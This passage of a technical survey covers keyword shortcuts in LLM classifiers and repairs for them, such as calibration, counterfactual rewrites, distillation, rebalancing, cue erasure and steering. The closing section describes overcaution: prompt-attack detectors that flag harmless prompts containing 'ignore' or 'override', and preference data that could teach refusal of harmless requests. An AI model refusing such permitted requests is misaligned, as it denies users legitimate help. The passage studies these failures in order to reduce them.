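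In 2026, Guo and Yuan tested two of these methods. The older one measures the preference on empty inputs such as "N/A". It restored the balance in only 16 of the 45 combinations in which one label had dominated the answers. The other, batch calibration, measures the preference as the average score over all the items to be labeled. It restored the balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the models' scores contained no useful information about the items even after the correction.

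The two classes were equally common in those tests, which suits batch calibration. The method could do harm on software settings. If it led a classifier to flag about half of the settings when only 21% were sensitive, precision could be at most about 42%.

Patel and colleagues found almost no benefit when they tested the same two methods. They ran 24 combinations of two models, three kinds of prompt and four sets of logs. They called a combination lopsided if the model flagged more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the excerpts, when the correct share was 50%. There were 11 lopsided combinations without correction, 10 with the older method and 12 with batch calibration. None of the eight combinations with retrieved examples was lopsided before correction, but two became lopsided with the older method. Relevant evidence about each item helped more than a general correction, as we would expect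 from the argument about single words.

### Several stages

A classifier can also combine several models or several steps. Ho, Etemadi and Su (2026), in *CppPerf*, used this approach to find code changes that make C++ programs faster. Programmers record each change as a commit, with a message describing it. The classifier has two phases:

1. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, read the message and the description of any linked issue. Each answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". If both answer "yes" or both answer "no", that becomes the label.
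2. Otherwise, Qwen3 8B also reads the changed code and answers "yes" or "no".

This limits computation, because the classifier reads the code only in doubtful cases. Ho and colleagues checked 405 commits by hand and found 31 real performance improvements. The classifier had flagged 15 commits, 13 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 87% and a recall of 42%. They accepted the low recall because they were building a collection of examples and cared more about its quality than its completeness.

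The precision estimate is based on only 15 flags, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A later step suggests it is towards the lower end. Of 493 flagged commits that the researchers managed to build and run, they removed 146 because the changes were not clearly aimed at speed, which leaves 70%. They did not test the two phases separately, so it is unknown how many errors were prevented by reading the code.

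The design is especially vulnerable to keyword errors. A message such as "Fix typo in performance report" might lead both models to answer "yes", and then neither would look at the code. Two models from the same family are especially likely to share such an association, but models from different companies can share it too. In the security logs, a majority vote would have removed the 350 false positives that came from only one or two models, but not the 19 that at least four shared. The models explained nearly all of those 19 by pointing to names.

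In the hypothetical system with 1,000 settings, one model found 90 of the 100 sensitive settings and wrongly flagged 110 settings with a keyword and 70 without, for a precision of 33%. Suppose a second model is equally accurate and the classifier flags a setting only if both answer "yes". If their errors are independent, the pair finds 81 sensitive settings and wrongly flags about 61 with a keyword and 7 without, which raises precision to 54%. If the same keywords mislead both models but their other errors are independent, all 110 false alarms with a keyword remain. Precision is then only 41%, and 94% of the false alarms involve a keyword.

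A second stage is more useful if it examines different evidence. One model could read the name and documentation while another reads the code with its names hidden. One stage could also be a conventional program. Neumüller and colleagues wrote rules that check for structures an algorithm needs, such as nested loops for bubble sort, and gave the model only the methods that passed. The rules excluded 97% of the methods and raised precision by 9 to 21 points, but they also excluded 99 of the 1,041 real implementations before the model could check them. A filter based on typical names excluded only 90% of the methods, yet it lost 131 of the real implementations.

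For gc_log_threshold_in_ms, a similar rule could check whether the program uses the setting's value only to decide what to log. Such rules fail when the analysis can't follow a value through the code. According to Wang and colleagues, this is why DiagConfig found only 38% of Cassandra's sensitive settings. A setting that the analysis can't follow should therefore go to the model or a person rather than automatically being labeled "not sensitive".

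The table compares the repairs. The figures come from different tasks, so they indicate the size of a cost but don't rank the methods.

| Repair | Access needed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper prompt | The prompt | Time to study errors and write criteria | Exclusions that are too broad hide real positives, and a wording that helps one model may harm another |
| More code or documentation | The source material for each item | Longer prompts | The added text contains more keywords |
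| Retrieved examples | A collection of labeled items | More than double the fee with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Examples with the same keyword and label strengthen the shortcut |
| Stricter threshold | Graded verdicts or probabilities | Recall of 28% in PerfSense's pilot | Confident keyword errors remain while true positives disappear |
| Hidden names | A program that can rename consistently | 4 to 5 points of recall for two of three models | The name may be the best evidence available |
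| Calibration | Label probabilities and about 50 unlabeled texts | About 20 extra model calls per task | It shifts every item alike, so errors tied to one word remain |
| Vote between models | Two or more models | At least twice as many model calls, and lower recall if all must agree | The models share the same error |
| Rule-based filter | Source code and someone to write the rules | 10% of true positives in algorithm recognition | Later stages can't recover what the filter excludes |

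## Reducing the error by retraining or editing the model

A more precise prompt or a stricter threshold doesn't change the model, which may associate "gc" with performance as strongly as before. Retraining and editing are meant to reduce the word's influence inside the model.

The methods a user can apply depend on access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading labeled examples. The customer can then use the customized model, but the company keeps the weights. This is enough for methods that only change the training examples. Methods that change the training procedure, retrain a single layer or alter the model's internal calculations need the weights, so in practice they are limited to open models.

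### Adding and rewriting training examples

The simplest repair is to add negative examples that contain the keyword to the training data. Dixon and colleagues blamed their classifier's false alarms on a shortage of harmless comments containing the word "gay". Judging from their figures, the training data had about 640 comments with the word, roughly 370 of them toxic. Lowering the toxic share to 10%, the level for comments in general, would have taken about 3,000 more harmless comments containing the word.

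A rarer keyword may not have enough real examples to add. A counterfactual rewrite creates new ones by changing an item just enough to reverse its correct label. For gc_log_threshold_in_ms, a rewrite could keep the name but change the code so that the value limits how long a garbage-collection pause may last, which would make the setting affect performance. Training on both versions pairs the same name with opposite labels, so the name alone no longer predicts the label. Minimal pairs for testing instead change the keyword and keep the label.

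In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews. They asked the workers to reverse each review's opinion, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a sports scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read all the rewrites and rejected about 2%. Each rewrite took about five minutes, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

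The table shows how accurately a small neural network classified other reviews after training.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Training on both the original and the edited reviews worked best, though some of that gain may come from having twice as many examples. Words the workers left unchanged, such as those that reveal a film's genre, now occurred equally often with both labels, so they stopped predicting the opinion. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar effect with sentence pairs. A network given only the second sentence of each pair labeled 69% of the original pairs correctly, but it did little better than guessing after training on both original and edited pairs.

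Complete balance removes useful evidence when the keyword predicts the label. In the invented system where 200 sensitive settings and 50 others had the keyword, rewriting all 250 would produce 250 of each. A classifier trained on them would estimate a 50% chance that a setting is sensitive from its name alone, although the right estimate for the original system is 80%. This does no harm when the code shows whether the setting is sensitive, but it lowers accuracy when the code is missing or unclear.

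### Why rewrites can fail

Rewrites may teach a model only the kinds of change that the workers made. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of two children eating a pizza. If workers turn a true statement into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking", the model can learn to compare verbs. The rest of the sentence appears with both labels, so the model may learn to ignore it and miss the error when someone changes "two children" to "three children".

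They analyze this with a simple mathematical model in which some features reliably indicate the label and others are spurious. Both kinds are equally strong in the training data. Rewrites that change all the reliable features make the model ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, the reliable features they leave alone look spurious too. Training with such incomplete rewrites gives a larger error than training without any if

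s < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

Here, s is the share of the reliable signal that the rewrites change, measured by its squared strength. Rewrites that cover half of the signal would therefore do more harm than good in this model. Real text is far less regular, so the 77% figure is not a target for real datasets.

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa separately on sets of 1,400 sentence pairs. One set contained ordinary pairs, and each of the others contained 700 originals with 700 rewrites of a single type. The table shows accuracy on three types of test pair.

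| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Rewrites that replace words | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| Rewrites that insert words | 68% | 79% | 55% |
| Rewrites that replace phrases | 77% | 76% | 67% |

Rewrites that inserted words improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Rewrites that replaced whole phrases had the most even results, within 3 points of the best score on each type of test pair, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. Rewrites worked better in a second task, answering yes/no questions, where those that replaced words raised accuracy on questions with inserted words from 57% to 67%.

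*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding rewritten examples to the training data improved results on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples did. The rewrites sometimes made models worse on tests designed to expose shortcuts. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason to collect rewrites as training data if writing a new example takes as long as rewriting an old one.

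For software settings, the rewrites should vary in what makes a setting harmless. If the code in every non-sensitive example writes to a log, the model may learn that logging means "not sensitive" and still flag a setting with "memory" in its name that only chooses a folder.

### A fine-tuned classifier for bug reports

Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce keyword errors if the training data already contain many negatives that contain the cue, as the concurrency bug reports collected by Shao and colleagues seem to. Their best classifier was a fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on both code and text. The table compares it with GPT-4o prompted with example patterns. Shao and colleagues used three sets of 3,640 reports, each with 182 concurrency bugs. The false positives are calculated from precision and recall.

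| Reports | GPT-4o precision | CodeBERT precision | GPT-4o false positives | CodeBERT false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 31% | 91% | about 375 | about 17 |
| Five other projects | 32% | 93% | about 305 | about 13 |
| Written after October 2023 | 41% | 91% | about 245 | about 17 |

CodeBERT's recall was at least 95% on all three sets, so it did not get its precision by answering "no" more often.

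Shao and colleagues' results limit how often keywords can have misled CodeBERT, although the study did not vary any keyword. Matching single words such as "lock" wrongly flagged about 1,300 of the harmless GitHub reports, while CodeBERT wrongly flagged only about 17. Even if all 17 contained one of those words, CodeBERT wrongly flagged just over 1% of the harmless reports that contained one.

Fine-tuning accounts for only part of the improvement. Each report came with a list of the patterns found in it, including judgments such as "Root cause: lock issue", which Shao and colleagues extracted with help from GPT-4o. Without the patterns, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Flagging every report that matched a root-cause pattern, without a trained classifier, had a precision of 69%. Asking GPT-4o whether a sentence about a lock describes the cause of the bug apparently works much better than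 asking whether the whole report is about concurrency.

A user could copy this design through a provider's fine-tuning service, since it changes only the text and labels of the training examples. The user would still need a few thousand reports that are already labeled or that another model can label.

### Learning from another model's labels

Using one model's answers to train a smaller one is called distillation. It saves labeling work, but the smaller model, the student, may copy the keyword errors of the larger one, the teacher. PerfMiner raises this question directly, because it searches for code changes that improve performance. Azad, Tariq and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LLM-Guided Mining of Performance-Related Commits at Scale*. They built it as follows:

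1. The teacher, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, read the message and code of each sampled commit. It labeled the commit "performance" or "not performance" and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers kept only labels with a confidence of at least 85, which left about 100,000 examples, roughly half of them positive.
3. They fine-tuned the student, a model with 125 million parameters, on these labels.
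4. They ran the student on a collection of 170 million commits, and it flagged about 335,000. By their estimate, the teacher would have needed almost 12 years on one graphics processor to label them all.

The next table shows results on 1,350 human-labeled commits, half of them performance-related. The false-positive rates are calculated from precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
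|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| Teacher | 91% | 90% | 9% |
| Student | 89% | 89% | 11% |

The student is much better than a keyword list and almost as good as its teacher. In a separate check of 384 commits that the student had flagged, 90% were about performance. The false positive rate among ordinary commits must be far lower than the 11% in the table, or false positives would have outnumbered the correct flags.

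However, its remaining errors look keyword-driven. Azad and colleagues found that the typical false positive had performance words in its message but only a neutral reorganization of the code. The typical missed commit had an improvement visible in the code that the message didn't mention. Training the student on messages alone lowered its precision only from 89% to 86%, so it seems to rely mostly on the messages.

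It is unknown whether the student inherited this from its teacher. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that the student can inherit the teacher's mistakes and that their check can't measure a bias towards explicit performance keywords. They don't describe the teacher's false positives. The student produced about 14 more false positives than the teacher on the labeled commits, so at least some of its errors were not inherited.

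The confidence filter could even create a shortcut that the teacher doesn't have. The teacher was prompted to report low confidence when a developer's intent was unclear. If it did so whenever the message and the code conflicted, the filter would have removed the examples that teach a student to check the code. The remaining examples would link performance words to the positive label more closely than real commits do. To test this, a researcher could run both models on harmless commits with performance words in their messages and count the errors they share.

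Distillation requires only the teacher's labels, not access to its weights. A user could train the student through a fine-tuning service or, as Azad and colleagues did, start from an open model. People should label the difficult negatives, because the teacher is least reliable on those examples.

### Rebalancing groups

A developer can change how much each existing training example counts instead of writing new ones. The first step is to divide the training data into groups by label and cue, which gives four groups when there are two labels and one keyword. The table shows these groups for the invented system, along with a balanced sample that takes the same number of examples from each.

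| Group | All settings | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, with keyword | 200 | 50 |
| Sensitive, no keyword | 300 | 50 |
| Not sensitive, with keyword | 50 | 50 |
| Not sensitive, no keyword | 450 | 50 |

In the balanced sample, half of the settings with the keyword are sensitive and half are not, so the keyword predicts nothing. But the smallest group limits the sample, which uses only 200 of the 1,000 settings. Last-layer retraining gets by with so few examples by adjusting only a small part of the model:

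1. Train the classifier on all the data in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each text into a list of numerical features, and the last layer weighs those features to score the labels.
3. Relearn the last layer's weights on the balanced sample.

Retraining only the last layer on a balanced sample can work if the frozen layers already detect the right evidence but the last layer relies too heavily on the keyword. This requires access to the model's internal features, which normally means access to its weights. With a closed model, a user can upload the balanced sample to a fine-tuning service, but has less control over which parts of the model change.

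Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on CivilComments, forming the groups from cues that their program UNMASK had found. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. Two labels and eight identities, such as "Christian" or "black", gave 16 combinations. Last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used groups labeled by people had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, so automatically found cues worked about as well.

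The improvement doesn't show that false positives fell. Before the repair, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so the errors there were missed abuse. A classifier can improve on such a group just by flagging more comments.

The best method also depends on the task. The next table gives Ravuru and Srivastava's results for BERT. Each MultiNLI group combines one of the dataset's three labels with the presence or absence of a negation.

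| Method | Toxic comments, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group | HANS, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59% | 62% | 52% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72% | 38% | – |
| Full retraining on balanced groups | 67% | 69% | 57% |
| Product of experts | 66% | 71% | 64% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65% | 73% | 65% |
| Erasing cue directions (LEACE) | 65% | 35% | 57% |

Last-layer retraining was the best method for toxic comments and one of the worst for natural language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues for toxicity all point to one label, so a new last layer can correct for them. The cues for inference are spread over three labels and involve the relation between two sentences, so the frozen features may not be good enough. The worst MultiNLI group has only 87 sentence pairs, but the drop from 62% to 38% is too large to come from just a few pairs.

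### Training against a model that sees only the cues

Product of experts, the method that did best on HANS, uses a second, very simple model that sees nothing but the cues. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_cue(label)

Of the 250 settings with the keyword, 200 are sensitive, so the cue model learns to estimate an 80% chance that such a setting is sensitive. If the main model starts at 50%, their combined estimate is 80%. Under the usual training rule, each example pushes the main model's score by the difference between the combined estimate and the correct answer. The 200 sensitive settings each push the score up by 0.2, and the other 50 each push it down by 0.8. Both total 40, so the main model gets no net push to learn the keyword. Without the cue model, every push would be 0.5, for a total of 100 up and 25 down, and the main model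 would learn to treat the keyword as a sign of sensitivity.

After training, the developer discards the cue model and uses the main model alone. The method requires control over the training procedure, which an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't offer.

To detect toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava combined product of experts with UNMASK's cues and with cues from three simpler methods, such as picking the ten words most closely tied to the toxic label. With UNMASK's cues, BERT wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments for all eight identities, which raised its accuracy on those comments by up to 6.1 points. However, it also missed more toxic comments for all eight, which lowered its accuracy on them by up to 5.9 points.

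This comparison is with the simpler cues. Compared with the untreated model, UNMASK's cues barely changed the average over all 16 groups (77.6%, against 77.7% with no repair), so the repair mostly moved errors from some groups to others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The same trade could be harmful for a tool like PerfSense, where missing a setting is worse than running an unnecessary test.

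Ravuru and Srivastava also reran their edited-text test on the repaired models. On BERT, last-layer retraining reduced the average effect of removing a cue by 62%, and product of experts reduced it by 52%, with large differences between runs. The test used the same cues that had guided the repairs, so the result doesn't show how the models would react to new ones.

### Erasing a cue from the model

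Editing methods try to remove a cue's influence directly. A model represents each text as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. If texts with a keyword tend to lie further along some direction than texts without it, a program can remove that direction. In the simplest case, with a direction v of length 1 and a text's representation h, the edited representation is:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

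LEACE is a more careful version that calculates the smallest change needed to stop any linear classifier from detecting the cue. It helped with toxic comments, as the table above shows, but it lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

A likely reason is that the keyword's direction overlaps with directions that carry useful evidence. Suppose the model has a direction for "affects performance", and its cosine with the keyword's direction is 0.6. If a text's representation lies entirely along the performance direction, erasing the keyword's direction would remove 0.6² = 36% of that signal. The overlap may be close to zero for a planted actor's name, but it is probably large for "cache" or "memory", since these words are about performance.

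In an experiment with film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava erased BERT's directions for opinion words such as "excellent" and "terrible". This lowered accuracy from 92% to 72%, although BERT had not depended on any of them individually. Retraining the last layer with the same words left accuracy almost unchanged.

Another option is to switch off the attention heads that carry a shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using their attribution method to find the heads that responded to the actors' names they had planted. They report that disabling these heads greatly reduced the names' effect and changed little else about the classification.

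Actors' names are also a favorable case for disabling heads, because a film-review classifier doesn't need the names. A head that responds to "gc" might also respond to "cache" in a setting that does control a cache, so disabling it could remove a useful signal. Disabling heads also leaves any part of the effect that passes through other parts of the model.

### Steering individual answers

The erasing methods change how the model handles every text. The method in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) instead determines for each text whether to correct the answer. The paper tests it on clinical notes, where a model has to determine, for example, whether a patient has diabetes. In one task, models tend to infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking, which is close to a keyword-driven false positive.

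The method doesn't need to know which word is misleading. It relies on how the model's preference develops from layer to layer:

1. At every layer, a program calculates the margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".
2. It compares the last layer with an early one, chosen as the point where the model first shows a clear preference.
3. If both layers favor the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, the program pushes the model towards that answer. If both favor "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no". In all other cases it does nothing.
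4. The push changes the scores of the two answers when the model writes its reply.

With the settings for Llama 3.1 8B, the push equals the early margin. Suppose the margin is 1.2 at the early layer and 1.0 at the end. The preference for "yes" has not grown, so the program subtracts 1.2 from the final margin, which leaves −0.2. The probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 45%, and the answer becomes "no".

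| Model | Task | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Diseases | 17.7% | 1.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Diseases | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Diseases | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Drug use | 78.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Eligibility for a clinical trial | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions about medical research | 34.5% | 4.9% |

The two columns are percentages of different totals. Llama was right about most diseases to begin with, so the first row amounts to roughly 400 corrected errors and 200 new ones.

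The method also made answers depend less on irrelevant words. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed Llama's answer about drug use in 31.7% of notes before the correction and 16.8% after it. Changing the patient's gender altered its answer about hypertension in 53.5% of notes before and 38.0% after. But for two of the 16 diseases, the answers became more sensitive to gender.

Sakib and colleagues had to decide case by case whether to correct a note. When they corrected every note, the share of correct "yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. Shifting every answer by the same amount, which is what calibration does with two labels, made the results worse at every strength they tried. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings also made the results worse, because it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

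Steering doesn't change the weights, but it requires reading the model's internal values at every layer, so it won't work with a closed model. Sakib and colleagues tested only medical tasks and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No one knows yet whether a keyword such as "gc" produces the same pattern in a much larger model that reads code.

### When training creates the error

Training can also introduce a keyword error or make an existing one worse. Joshi and He found that the rewritten sentence pairs collected by Kaushik and colleagues had strengthened two familiar shortcuts, the links between negation and contradiction and between shared words and entailment. Adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence's meaning. If many workers do it, a model trained on their rewrites can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, even though the dataset was meant to remove such shortcuts.

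Training a model to refuse prompt attacks, or training a separate detector to catch them, carries a similar risk. If nearly every training example with "ignore" or "override" is an attack, the model can usually get these examples right from the word alone, and may not learn when the word is harmless. The detectors that Shire and Kim trained fit this explanation, since they flagged harmless prompts about security far more often than ordinary ones, and more often than a fixed keyword list did.

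Developers train models on data showing which answers people prefer, and this data could have the same effect. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. In its safety section, 89% of the answers with apologetic words such as "sorry" were preferred. Answers containing a refusal were always preferred when the prompt involved personal information. They did not test whether any model had learned this pattern, but a model that had might refuse a harmless request about a fictional person's credit card.

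As with "gay" in toxic comments, the remedy is to add harmless prompts that contain the suspicious words to the training data, with the helpful answer as the correct one. These prompts should use the words in many ways, such as a question about how to override a method in a program or an instruction to ignore blank rows in a table. If they were all about programming, the model might learn to treat programming vocabulary as a sign that a prompt is harmless. A developer can do this training through a fine-tuning service. The developer should keep some suspicious words out of the training data to test whether the model has learned more than a list of exceptions.
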